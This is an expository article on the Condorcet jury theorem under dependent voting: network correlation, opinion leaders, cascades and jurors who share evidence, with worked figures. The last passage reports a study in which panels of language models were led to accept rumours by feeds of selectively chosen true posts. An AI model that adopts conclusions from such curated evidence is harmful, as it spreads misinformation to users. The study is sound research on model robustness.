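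A more general version allows correlation between voters who are not directly linked. Pivato multiplies the number of people r steps from a typical voter by the largest covariance possible at that distance, and requires the sum of these products over all distances to be finite. On a square grid, where at most 4r people are r steps away, it is enough for covariance to fall by any constant factor per step. In a branching network where everyone has three links, the number of people doubles with each step, so covariance must more than halve. This condition is stricter than the conclusion alone needs. If there is a fixed limit on anyone's number of links and covariance fades to zero with distance, however slowly, the average covariance still vanishes as the group grows, because almost all pairs are far apart. The stricter condition ensures that V shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

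Pivato also asks whether discussion would spoil the result. In the model, people hold numerical opinions, and each person replaces their own with a weighted average of everyone's. A person's total influence is the sum of the weights everyone gives to that person's opinion. Pivato argues that if nobody's total influence exceeds a fixed limit D, however large the group, discussion multiplies the variance of the average opinion by at most D². If the variance before discussion approaches zero as the group grows, the variance after discussion would therefore do so too.

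That proof works only if no covariance is negative. Suppose the group consists of two equal factions whose errors are exactly opposite, so that they cancel. If each member of one faction now adopts the opinion of a different member of the other, nobody's total influence exceeds two, yet everybody ends up with the same error. This is a problem for Pivato's suggestion to seek negative correlation through a free press, adversarial trials or opposing parties, because the errors may stop cancelling when the two sides persuade each other.

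### When the average covariance does not vanish

Vanishing covariance is sufficient for near-certainty but not necessary, as the groups with an infallible majority showed. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, establish how much variance is compatible with it. If very large majorities are practically certain to be right, then

$$V\le\left(p-\tfrac12\right)(1-p)$$

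where p and V now stand for the lower limits of average competence and variance as the group grows. The share of correct votes is then almost always between one half and 1. Given its mean, it varies most when it is always at one end or the other, and the right-hand side is the variance in that case. At competence 0.7 the limit is 0.06. For equally competent voters this means an average correlation of 2/7, the same threshold that Liu found for three interchangeable voters.

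A second necessary condition is that the average distance between the share of correct votes and its mean be at most 2(2p − 1)(1 − p) in the limit. Neither condition implies the other, and neither is sufficient. For every combination of p and V that the first condition allows, except p = 1, Peleg and Zamir construct one group that becomes infallible and another that does not.

One of their constructions shows why the average covariance must stay small, not just become small occasionally. Voters join in alternating blocks, without end. Those in odd blocks all cast the same vote, while those in even blocks vote independently. After each even block, the independent voters vastly outnumber the rest, and V is close to zero. After each odd block, the identical voters have a majority of one, so they decide the vote and the group is no more reliable than a single person.

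At competence 0.7, an average correlation that settles between 0 and 2/7 does not determine whether a very large group is infallible. But a low enough correlation still guarantees that the majority is more accurate than a single member. By a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a wrong majority is at most V/(V + (p̄ − ½)²), where V is the variance of the fraction of correct votes and p̄ is the average competence. For a very large group of competence 0.7, this bound is below 30%, a single member's error rate, whenever the average correlation is below about 0.08.

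Near-certainty is still possible when voters act strategically. Peleg and Zamir use Andrew McLennan's 1998 theorem about voters who all want the group to be right. If a way of voting makes the group as accurate as possible, no voter can improve its accuracy by changing strategy alone. So if any way of voting leads to near-certainty, there is also an equilibrium that does. In one of their examples, a minority of jurors receive independent and mostly correct signals, while the rest always receive the wrong one. A large jury fails if everyone follows their signal, but if the misinformed majority toss coins instead, their votes cancel out and the informed minority decides correctly.

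### Which groups qualify

The condition is most plausible for people who make their own observations in many different places and have few contacts compared with the size of the group. Even then, a mistake in a manual that they all use would correlate their errors. The correlation is probably never exactly zero in a real group, so in practice it needs to be small compared with the margin of competence. If every pair has a correlation of 0.001, Chebyshev's cap on the chance of a wrong majority in a huge group is about 0.5% at competence 0.7, but at competence 0.51 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

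The network model may not fit national electorates. Pivato points out that people choose friends who already share their opinions, whereas the model treats links and opinions as arising separately. Concentrated media ownership also means that most voters get their information from a few sources. Pivato notes that many proposals for deliberative democracy use randomly selected assemblies, which can counter the effect of like-minded friendships. Random selection would not help if every member had watched the same news.

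Jurors who hear the same testimony do not count as such a group, however little they talk, because the shared evidence limits how accurate they can be. Repeated answers from one language model do not count either, because every pair of answers is equally correlated.

### Why this says little about small panels

A limit theorem describes what happens as a group grows without bound, so the first nine voters have no effect on the limit. Nine people who always vote alike could be the first members of a group whose majority becomes almost certain to be right as more people join.

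In the clustered group above, nine voters from nine different clusters are independent, so, as found earlier, their majority is right 90% of the time and one in 2,000 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. If all nine come from a single cluster, their majority is right 80% of the time. They are unanimous on 52% of questions, and 29% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. The group as a whole satisfies every condition of the theorem, but the reliability of a small panel drawn from it still depends on which members are picked.

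Chebyshev's cap is also too loose to be useful at this size. For nine independent voters of competence 0.7, it caps the chance of a wrong majority at 58%, while the actual chance is 10%. For three independent voters, or for nine with a correlation of 0.2, the cap exceeds 100%. Influence also cannot stay very local in a panel of nine. If each member has just two close contacts, a quarter of all pairs are linked, compared with about one pair in 6,700 in the city of a million.

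Even for large groups, the variance argument does not show that unanimous verdicts can be trusted. Suppose that n voters are all wrong on a fraction 1/n of questions, and on the rest are independently right with probability 0.7. As n grows, the average covariance goes to zero, and so does the majority's error rate, which is about 1% with 100 voters and 0.01% with 10,000. But 100 independent voters of this competence almost never all agree, so nearly every unanimous verdict is on a question that everybody gets wrong.

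## Voters who follow an opinion leader

Influence does not stay local when everybody follows one broadcaster. The usual model has an opinion leader who announces an answer before the vote but does not vote. The leader need not be a person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) gives the example of an advertising campaign, and *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) mentions extreme weather that disturbs many sensors at once.

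The standard model of voters who follow an opinion leader comes from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989). It was also meant to describe machines that work only if most of their components do. On each question, each voter copies the leader with probability c and otherwise judges independently, with probability p of being right. The leader is also right with probability p, so copying leaves each voter's competence unchanged and only makes voters more likely to be wrong together.

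### How much copying a large majority can tolerate

A voter's chance of being right depends on whether the leader is right:

$$q=\begin{cases}c+(1-c)p & \text{if the leader is right}\\ (1-c)p & \text{if the leader is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Once the leader's answer is fixed, the voters are independent, so this is the earlier model of question-level competence with only two values of q. The first value is always above one half, so a very large majority is right whenever the leader is. When the leader is wrong, a very large majority is still right if (1 − c)p is above one half, which means

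$$c<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

Below this threshold, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, as in Condorcet's theorem. Above it, the majority in a very large group almost always matches the leader's answer, so its accuracy approaches the leader's.

With p = 0.6, the threshold is a copying rate of 1/6. When the leader is wrong, 54% of voters are still expected to be right if they copy a tenth of the time, but only 48% if they copy a fifth of the time.

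| Chance of copying | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 | Very large majority | Unanimity error rate, 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 97.9% | practically 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 70.5% | 73.7% | 64.1% | 60% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% | 17% |

At c = 0.2, accuracy peaks at about 75% with 37 voters, then falls back to a single voter's accuracy as the group grows. This decline is hard to foresee from the nine-voter column, where the first three rows differ by less than three points.

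The threshold copying rate is never above one half, so if voters copy the leader half the time or more, their majority will not reliably be right when the leader is wrong, however competent they are. The threshold is very low for voters who are only slightly better than chance. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge 2025) considers 500,000 voters who are each right with probability 0.505. If they vote independently, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a trillion. If each copies an equally competent leader 1% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time.

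The variance of q is c²p(1 − p), so the error correlation between two voters is c², while the correlation between a voter and the leader is c. In *Courts of Many Minds*, Spiekermann and Goodin (2012) warn against treating the probability of following as the correlation coefficient. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates a leader's influence to standard measures of correlation for voters of unequal competence. At c = 0.2, the correlation between voters is only 0.04, and the effective number of votes can reach 25. A majority of 25 independent voters would be right 85% of the time, but a majority of a very large crowd of these voters is right only 60% of the time.

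### Unanimous followers

Suppose nine voters of competence 0.6 copy an equally competent leader half the time. Each is right with probability 0.8 when the leader is right and 0.3 when the leader is wrong. Almost all unanimous verdicts agree with the leader, so the chance of a unanimous right answer is about 0.6 × 0.8⁹, or 8.1%, and that of a unanimous wrong answer is about 0.4 × 0.7⁹, or 1.6%. About 17% of unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong, compared with 2.5% for independent voters.

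As a panel grows, its unanimous verdicts become more reliable, even though its majority verdicts become less so. Each additional agreeing vote lowers the odds of error because that voter may have judged independently. In a large panel, each such vote multiplies the odds by 7/8, compared with 2/3 if all voters were independent. With 25 voters, only 2.3% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, but the panel is unanimous on only about one question in 430. If everybody always copied the leader, every verdict would be unanimous and 40% would be wrong at any panel size.

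Spiekermann and Goodin use the case of an opinion leader to show that a landslide is weak evidence by itself. A large electorate of independent voters with competence 0.51 is very likely to be right by a narrow margin, while an influential leader who is wrong can produce a landslide for the wrong answer. In the example above, a very large crowd would split about 80–20 behind a leader who is right and 70–30 behind one who is wrong. Someone who knew c and p exactly could use the margin to tell which had happened, and would side with the minority after a 70–30 vote, but in practice nobody knows them that well.

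### Estlund's case for deference

In *13 theorems in search of truth* (1983), Grofman, Owen and Feld modelled voters who follow a leader. Owen's result, subtitled "Think for Yourself, John", was that copying can drastically reduce a group's accuracy. The philosopher David Estlund considers the subtitle unwarranted. In *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), he argues that following a better-informed leader can make voters more competent without making them dependent on one another.

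Two voters can both depend on the same opinion leader and still be independent of each other. This happens if the leader is always right and each voter separately follows the leader 70% of the time and votes the other way 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 70% of the time, regardless of how the other votes.

When the leader is fallible, Estlund's argument relies on voters knowing when to disagree. For example, a voter might side with the *New York Times* editorials seven times in ten and reject them mostly on subjects where the paper's judgment is poor. Deference is "blind" if voters are no more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Estlund accepts that blind deference makes voters dependent except in special cases.

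Estlund's example has a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters, A and B. There are eight possible outcomes:

| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both voters right | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Only A right | 0.24 | 0 |
| Only B right | 0.24 | 0 |
| Neither voter right | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Each voter is right with probability 0.6 and agrees with the leader with probability 0.6. The two voters are both right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6², so their votes are independent. Estlund compares them with two voters of competence 0.55 who ignore the leader and agree with the leader 53% of the time. Deferring to the leader raises competence from 0.55 to 0.6, apparently with no drawback.

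The two voters in this example are independent overall because three contributions to their covariance add up to zero. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.625, but both are right with probability only 0.325, compared with 0.391 if they were independent. Their correlation in this case is −0.28. When the leader is wrong, they are perfectly correlated, with both right half the time and both wrong half the time. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the covariances in these two cases contribute −0.0525 and +0.05 to the overall covariance. The remaining +0.0025 arises because both voters are more likely to be right when the leader is right.

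When voters copy a leader at random, nothing cancels the positive covariance that comes from sharing that leader. Suppose the leader is right 80% of the time, and voters copy the leader one time in eight and otherwise judge independently with competence 4/7. Individually, they are indistinguishable from Estlund's voters: they are right with probability 0.625 when the leader is right and 0.5 when the leader is wrong, and they agree with the leader 60% of the time. But their covariance is 0.0025, and their correlation is about 0.01. In general, if the leader's competence is ℓ, the covariance of random copiers is c²ℓ(1 − ℓ), where c is the copying rate. This is positive unless they never copy or the leader is always right or always wrong. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters here, because one in eight is the copying rate at which voters of competence 4/7 do no better than chance when the leader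 is wrong. The majority of a very large group of them would therefore be right 90% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters would be practically certain to be right.

Estlund concedes that it is hard to imagine a mechanism that would produce opposite dependencies in the two cases, and offers a second example in which the voters are supposed to be independent in both cases but are not quite. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, but both are right with probability 0.2375 instead of 0.25. Changing the numbers would not fix the example, because two voters who are exactly independent in both cases, and who both do better when the leader is right, must be positively correlated overall.

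The larger problem is that negative correlation has to offset the leader's effect, but the more voters there are, the less negative their correlation can be. With the same correlations between every pair, Estlund's first example can include at most three voters, and the second at most 20. Estlund suggests that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, could still count as at least 9,980 independent votes. In a faction of 500 whose leader is right 80% of the time, that would require voters' accuracy to be less than six percentage points higher when their leader is right than when their leader is wrong. In Estlund's examples, it is 12.5 points higher.

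Estlund is right that following a leader does not prove that voters are dependent. Voters who are good at spotting a leader's mistakes also lose less independence than those who copy at random. But a large group can stay independent only if the leader's errors have almost no effect on its average competence, and it is hard to see why ordinary deference would work that way. Estlund's more useful point is that deference can raise competence, which may improve a small panel's decisions even when its members lose independence.

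### Leaders who know more than their followers

Spiekermann and Goodin allow the leader's competence ℓ to differ from the voters' own, so a voter's overall competence becomes cℓ + (1 − c)p. The threshold for c stays the same because it depends only on how often voters are right when the leader is wrong. When c is above the threshold, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches ℓ as the number of voters grows.

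Suppose nine voters each copy an opinion leader half the time and otherwise use their own judgment. The leader is right 90% of the time, and the voters' own judgment is right 60% of the time. Each voter is then right 75% of the time, and their majority is right 89% of the time, up from 73% without the leader. But their unanimous verdicts are wrong 3.2% of the time, up from 2.5%. If the voters were independent and each right 75% of the time, only about one unanimous verdict in 20,000 would be wrong.

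Several leaders are usually safer than one. Suppose voters of competence 0.6 copy their leader a fifth of the time, and half follow each of two independent leaders, also of competence 0.6. In a very large electorate, the majority is then wrong only when both leaders are wrong, so it is right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one leader. Adding a third leader can lower accuracy, however. If the voters copy half the time, two leaders still give 84%, but three give only 65%, because two wrong leaders can now outweigh a right one. Spiekermann and Goodin describe their own results for two leaders as an anomaly.

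People presumably follow a leader more if they think the leader is good. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, argue that this can make a good leader worse for a large group than a mediocre one. In their example, voters have competence 0.55 on their own, so the threshold is 0.09. They follow a leader of competence 0.8 with probability 0.2, and a leader of competence 0.6 with probability 0.05. With 399 voters, the majority is right about 80% of the time under the better leader and 93% under the worse one. With nine voters, it is right 72% of the time under the better leader and 63% under the worse one, because a small group has few independent judgements to lose.

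In the extreme case, voters are perfectly rational and know exactly how reliable the leader is. If the leader is even slightly more reliable than each voter's private information, every voter does best to follow the leader. The votes then add nothing to the leader's opinion, and the group is exactly as accurate as the leader, whatever its size.

### Unequal voters and more than two options

Karge and colleagues extend the model to voters of different competence who choose among any number of options. Voters may approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Some voters may be unreliable or even malicious. The group only needs some positive margin d by which, averaged over voters, the chance of privately approving the correct option exceeds the chance of approving any particular wrong one. A very large group then almost certainly picks the correct option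 if

$$c<\frac{d}{1+d}$$

whatever the leader's competence. When there are two options and each voter must choose one, d is 2p − 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier threshold.

They also calculate how many voters are enough. With m options, the group is right with probability at least P if the number of voters is at least

$$\frac{2}{\bigl(d(1-c)-c\bigr)^2}\,\ln\frac{m-1}{1-P}$$

With two options, p = 0.6, and a target of 95%, this comes to 150 voters if nobody copies, about 940 if they copy 10% of the time, and about 15,000 if they copy 15% of the time. The number of voters required grows without limit as the copying rate c approaches the threshold of 1/6.

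The formula is conservative because it has to hold for the worst possible leader. At a copying rate of 10%, about 200 voters would be enough if the leader's competence were also 0.6. Karge and colleagues derive a tighter condition that uses the leader's competence. In their simulations, even this condition usually required four to ten times as many voters as necessary, and occasionally 20 times as many.

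Karge shows that the same guarantee holds when some voters follow the leader more readily than others, if c is replaced by the average copying rate. The guarantee can be used to compare the benefits of less copying and more competence. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.2, lowering the copying rate by about five percentage points protects the group against a wrong leader as much as raising d by ten points. This compares worst-case guarantees, so it is less informative about a group whose leader is nearly always right.

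### Voters who see earlier votes

When people vote in sequence and can see earlier votes, the first few voters can become the leaders. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analyse this case in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, each person has a private clue that points to the right answer with probability p, and sees earlier voters' choices but not their clues. Everyone wants to be right and reasons correctly, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

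The first voter follows their own clue. The second does the same if their clue agrees with the first vote, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two votes agree, they outweigh any single clue, so the third voter joins them regardless of their own clue. The fourth voter therefore learns nothing from the third vote and does the same, as does every later voter, in what is called an informational cascade. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third voter is in the same position as the first.

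The first two votes are both right with probability p(1 + p)/2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. With p = 0.6 these are 48% and 28%, which leaves 24% for a split. Since the process restarts after each split, the probability that a long sequence ends in a correct cascade is

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At p = 0.6, the majority of nine such voters is right about 63% of the time, and adding thousands more voters hardly changes that.

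Unanimous verdicts are common here, but they are only slightly more reliable than the judgment of a single voter. The nine voters all agree whenever the first two do, which happens on 76% of questions. Of those unanimous verdicts, 37% are wrong, compared with 40% of the decisions of a voter with no one to follow. Both unanimity figures are the same for any panel of two or more, so agreeing votes after the second add no evidence. The result depends somewhat on how voters break ties. If undecided voters follow their own clue instead of tossing a coin, 31% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

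Later voters still gain from following the others, because a voter in a cascade is right slightly more often than one who relies on a single clue. But the group is worse off because it never learns the later voters' clues. Spiekermann and Goodin, who apply the theory to courts that look to earlier or foreign rulings, point out that the theory assumes each decision-maker cares only about getting their own decision right. Someone who cared about the group's accuracy might have reason to follow their own clue even when it conflicts with the earlier votes.

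Modest new public evidence can also reverse a cascade, however many people have joined, because the cascade may rest on only two votes. If voters could see each other's clues as well as their choices, a long enough run of opposing clues would correct an early mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a later review, stresses that watching others can pool information efficiently as well as block learning entirely. For a panel of nine, the simplest remedy is to collect all the votes before revealing any. With p = 0.6 and independent clues, this raises majority accuracy from 63% to 73% and cuts the unanimity error rate from 37% to 2.5%.

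## Jurors who all see the same evidence

Collecting all the votes before revealing any of them stops voters from copying one another, but it does not help if they have all read the same misleading file. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and that the jurors cannot explain how it got there unless that person was present. Adding a thousand jurors would not correct the error, because the same hair would mislead them too.

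### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Dietrich and List contrast two kinds of jury. In the first, each juror views the crime scene from a different angle and gets a separate item of evidence. If these items are independent once the truth is fixed, Condorcet's theorem applies, because every new juror brings new evidence. In the second, all the jurors hear the same testimony and see the same exhibits, so a large jury has no more evidence than a small one. Real juries are usually of the second kind, partly because the law forbids jurors to use anything they learn outside the courtroom. Dietrich and List think that many committees and expert panels are too.

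In a causal diagram of jurors with separate evidence, an arrow runs directly from the truth (guilty or not guilty) to each vote. When the jurors share the same evidence, an arrow runs from the truth to the evidence and others run from the evidence to the votes, with no direct arrow from the truth to any vote.

Such diagrams satisfy the parental Markov condition, which means that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it is independent of everything it does not influence. If jurors see separate evidence, their votes are therefore independent once we know the truth. When they all see the same evidence, knowing the truth is not enough, because one juror's error is a sign that the evidence may have misled the others too. Their votes are then independent only once we know the evidence.

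The results hold as long as the evidence is the only link between the truth and the votes. The truth does not have to cause the evidence, which may come before the crime, as when a defendant buys a gun two days earlier.

Shared evidence is much like an opinion leader, except that a voter who ignores the leader still has a private judgement that tends towards the truth, while a juror who misreads the evidence has no other information. In the leader model, these jurors are like voters who toss a fair coin whenever they don't copy the leader, which makes the threshold copying rate zero.

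### The ideal interpretation and the three assumptions

Dietrich and List assume that every possible body of evidence e has a best possible interpretation, f(e). This is the verdict of an ideal observer who knows all the evidence and interprets it perfectly, but does not know the truth. The evidence is misleading when this ideal verdict is wrong. In the hair example, the ideal verdict is "guilty" but the correct verdict is "not guilty".

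The model makes three assumptions:

- Common signal: once the evidence is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to how the jurors vote.
- Independence given the evidence: once the evidence is fixed, one juror's vote says nothing about another's.
- Competence given the evidence: for every body of evidence, each juror votes for the ideal interpretation with a probability above one half.

The common-signal and independence assumptions follow from the diagram, but the competence assumption does not. It is demanding because it has to hold for confusing evidence as well as clear evidence. The probability can vary with the evidence, however, and Dietrich and List suggest 0.95 for overwhelming evidence and 0.55 for ambiguous evidence.

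### Why accuracy stops short of certainty

The proof applies Condorcet's reasoning to the jurors' reading of the evidence instead of to the truth. Given a body of evidence e, the jurors vote independently, and each votes for f(e) with probability pₑ, which is above one half. By Condorcet's theorem, the probability that the majority votes for f(e) therefore approaches 1 as the jury grows.

This holds for every body of evidence, so it also holds on average over all of them. (The average and the limit can be exchanged because probabilities cannot exceed 1.) The majority of a very large jury therefore almost always gives the ideal verdict, and as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches that of the ideal verdict, which is t, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

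If jurors read all evidence equally well, with probability p, there is also a formula for a jury of any odd size n. Let Mₙ be the majority accuracy of n independent voters of competence p. The majority is right if it reads sound evidence correctly or misreads misleading evidence, which has probability

$$t\,M_n+(1-t)(1-M_n)$$

As Mₙ goes to 1, this goes to t.

If the ideal verdict is always whichever the evidence makes more probable, then t is an upper limit on accuracy for juries of every size and for every way of combining their votes. The votes contain no information about the truth beyond what is in the evidence, so someone who sees only the votes can't do better than an ideal observer who sees the evidence.

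Evidence can be misleading for ordinary reasons. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, mention a trial in which all the witnesses lie, and a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative.

### Nine jurors and one body of evidence

Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, whichever verdict is correct, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. Each juror's competence is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

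All nine jurors read the evidence correctly with probability 0.7⁹, or 4.035%, and all misread it with probability 0.3⁹, or 0.002%. Their unanimous verdict is wrong if they all read misleading evidence correctly or all misread sound evidence. Since the evidence is misleading with probability 0.1, this happens with probability 0.1 × 4.035% + 0.9 × 0.002%, or 0.405%. The jurors are unanimous in 4.037% of cases, so 10.04% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

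| Jurors | Majority accuracy | Share of cases with a unanimous vote | Unanimity error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.7% | 37% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 82.1% | 4% | 10.04% |
| 25 | 88.6% | 0.01% | 10.00% |
| 101 | 90.0% | practically never | 10.00% |

Enlarging the jury beyond nine still makes the majority more accurate, but it can lower the error rate of unanimous verdicts only from 10.04% to 10%.

When nine jurors agree, the odds that they have read the evidence correctly are about 2,050 to 1, the same as the odds that a unanimous vote by nine independent voters of competence 0.7 is right. Their verdict is therefore almost certainly the one the evidence supports. But it still has a 10% chance of being false, the same chance as if the ideal observer had given it.

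A less lopsided vote is nearly as informative. With even prior odds, a verdict that wins by m votes is right with probability

$$t-\frac{2t-1}{K+1},\qquad K=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

The probability that a verdict is right depends only on the margin, as in Condorcet's own rule, but widening the margin soon adds little. A 6–3 verdict is right 84% of the time, a 7–2 verdict 89% and a 9–0 verdict 90%.

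The error correlation between two of these jurors is only 0.064, which would not look alarming. If question-level competence instead followed a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, 1.8% of the panel's unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

### Guilt beyond reasonable doubt

Suppose a court convicts only if the probability of guilt, given the jury's vote, is above 95%. Under Condorcet's premises, a large enough unanimous jury always meets this standard unless guilt was impossible to begin with. Dietrich and List show that when jurors share the same evidence, the standard may be impossible to meet, however large the jury.

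Let g be the probability of guilt before the trial. Let t₁ be the probability that the evidence supports guilt when the defendant is guilty, and t₀ the probability that it supports innocence when the defendant is innocent. As the jury grows, the probability of guilt given a unanimous guilty vote approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-g}{g}\cdot\dfrac{1-t_0}{t_1}}$$

When all jurors see the same evidence, even a unanimous vote cannot raise the probability of guilt above the probability of guilt given that the evidence supports it. With even prior odds and evidence that misleads 10% of the time, that limit is 90%. A court that requires a higher probability could never convict, even on the unanimous vote of ten million jurors in Dietrich and List's example. If the defendant was picked more or less at random and had one chance in a thousand of being guilty, the same unanimous vote leaves the probability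 of guilt below 1%.

A very large jury is very unlikely to be unanimous. If each juror reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.7, the vote will almost certainly split about 70–30. Dietrich and List prove that this split leads to the same limit as a unanimous vote.

Conviction becomes possible if the grounds for suspicion before the trial are stronger or the evidence implicates innocent people less often. In the example, either g would have to be above 68%, or the evidence would have to implicate fewer than 4.7% of innocent defendants.

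The result also depends on what question the jurors are answering. In a note, Dietrich and List suggest that the ideal observer might vote "guilty" only when the evidence makes guilt more probable than some strict threshold. If that threshold is the court's 95%, and everyone starts from the same prior probability, the impossibility disappears. Guilt is then more than 95% probable whenever the ideal verdict is "guilty", so a large enough majority for guilt justifies conviction. Weak evidence instead leads to more acquittals of guilty defendants. The impossibility therefore affects juries whose members vote on a less demanding question, such as whether the defendant is more likely guilty than not.

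### Clear evidence and murky evidence

The 10% figure assumes that jurors read all evidence equally well. If some evidence is easier to read, unanimity makes it more likely that the evidence in this case is clear, and clear evidence may be more or less trustworthy than average.

Suppose half of all cases have clear evidence and half have murky evidence, and each juror reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.9 if it is clear and 0.55 if it is murky. Nearly all unanimous verdicts by nine jurors then come from clear cases. If the evidence is misleading in 4% of clear cases and 16% of murky ones, it is misleading in 10% of cases overall, but only 4.3% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the two rates are swapped, the overall rate is still 10%, but 16% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

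Clear evidence is probably more reliable in ordinary cases, but someone who fabricates evidence has good reason to make it clear. The value of a unanimous verdict therefore depends on how often clear evidence misleads, which can only be learned from cases where the truth later came out.

### Jurors who notice different things

Jurors in the same courtroom do not all notice the same things. One may miss the defendant's smile, and another may miss an entry in a phone record. The model allows for this because it requires only that whatever a juror uses is part of the shared evidence. Differences in attention count as different ways of reading that evidence, so the ceiling on the jury's accuracy stays the same.

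Jurors who all see the same evidence can violate the competence assumption. Suppose the phone record clears the defendant, but only a third of jurors notice it and the rest vote to convict. The ideal verdict is "not guilty", yet a larger jury is more likely to convict by majority vote.

In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) calculate how attentive jurors need to be. In their model, evidence comes from several sources, and each juror has access to only some of them. One example has five sources. Any one alone would lead to the right answer 69% of the time, and all five together would do so 86.8% of the time, which is the ceiling on the jury's accuracy. The majority vote of a very large jury is sure to reach this ceiling if each juror has access to each source with a probability comfortably above 0.87. More than half the jurors then have all five sources,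 because 0.87⁵ is about one half. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows how much attention the competence assumption can require.

### Pooling private evidence

Discussion can make up for what individual jurors miss. In the same model, jurors share each of their sources with some probability, and the others take in what they hear with some probability. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide the shortfall below the ceiling into two parts. Discussion can close the efficiency gap, which comes from poor use of the evidence that members hold between them. It cannot close the information gap, which comes from sources that nobody in the group has, but new members may bring those sources.

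In the main illustration, each person initially has access to each of the five sources with probability 0.2, shares it with probability 0.5 and absorbs what others share with probability 0.85. The majority's accuracy approaches the ceiling as the group grows if people discuss the evidence, but stays below it at any group size if they don't. A group of nine still has about an even chance of missing at least one source altogether.

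Pooling evidence also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. Suppose nine jurors each have a private clue that is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If they vote in secret, their majority is right 90% of the time and, as before, only one in 2,000 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. Now suppose they first tell each other their clues and all reason perfectly. Every juror sides with the majority of the clues, so the group is still right 90% of the time, but every verdict is unanimous and 10% of them are wrong. Because the jurors now share the same evidence, their final vote no longer shows whether the clues split 5–4 or agreed 9–0. They could preserve that information by recording their opinions before the discussion.

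Partial sharing can make the majority less accurate. Suppose each member of a very large group has one private source, of the same quality as the five above, and one member's source then becomes known to everyone. The other members now have two sources each, which raises their competence from 69% to 76%. But the majority, which was practically certain to be right, is now right only 84% of the time, because the shared source influences every vote.

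Dietrich and Spiekermann call this "overcounting widespread evidence", and in their simulations it explains every case in which deliberation does harm. They find four such cases: when members' evidence does not overlap initially, when people share evidence very badly but absorb it very well, when some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and when some is much easier to absorb. In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) model people who disclose private information to persuade each other, and also find that this improves the group's performance only under certain conditions.

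Dietrich and List would count the discussion as part of the shared evidence. That is reasonable for a jury that discusses only what it heard in court. But if members bring private knowledge, a larger group has more evidence to discuss, so the ceiling on its accuracy is higher.

### Gathering more evidence

The ceiling exists because the amount of evidence is fixed. It is 87% in the example with five sources, but it would be 94% with ten and 99% with twenty. If investigators could keep finding independent sources forever, the ceiling would approach 100%, and Condorcet's conclusion would hold again.

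New evidence can reduce the chance of error far more than new jurors can. The nine jurors who agree on evidence that misleads 10% of the time have a 10% chance of being wrong. If nine more jurors read the same evidence and agree, that chance stays at 10%. If the nine newcomers instead read a second, independent body of evidence of the same quality and reach the same verdict, it falls to about 1.2%.

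The errors in the second body of evidence must be independent of those in the first. Ten further tests from a laboratory that mislabelled the original sample would be new evidence, but they would repeat the mistake. Courts also have to stop investigating at some point, and jurors usually cannot investigate at all. *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems*, a 2016 study of simulated juries whose members both investigate and deliberate, found that when a simple majority decides, a larger jury is always better in principle, but the gain beyond 12 to 15 jurors is likely to be negligible.

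### Language models that read one feed

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) tested panels of language models that, like jurors at a trial, all saw the same evidence. The experiment used 1,090 rumours, some false and others unverified, from Twitter discussions of six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, the models read a feed of posts that were individually true and together suggested the rumour without establishing it.

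The experiment used fourteen models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Five separate runs of a model analysed each feed. Each run reported its own conclusions, reasoning and confidence before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The lowest rate was 42.4%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was also the newest model in the test, from October 2025, so current models may well do better.

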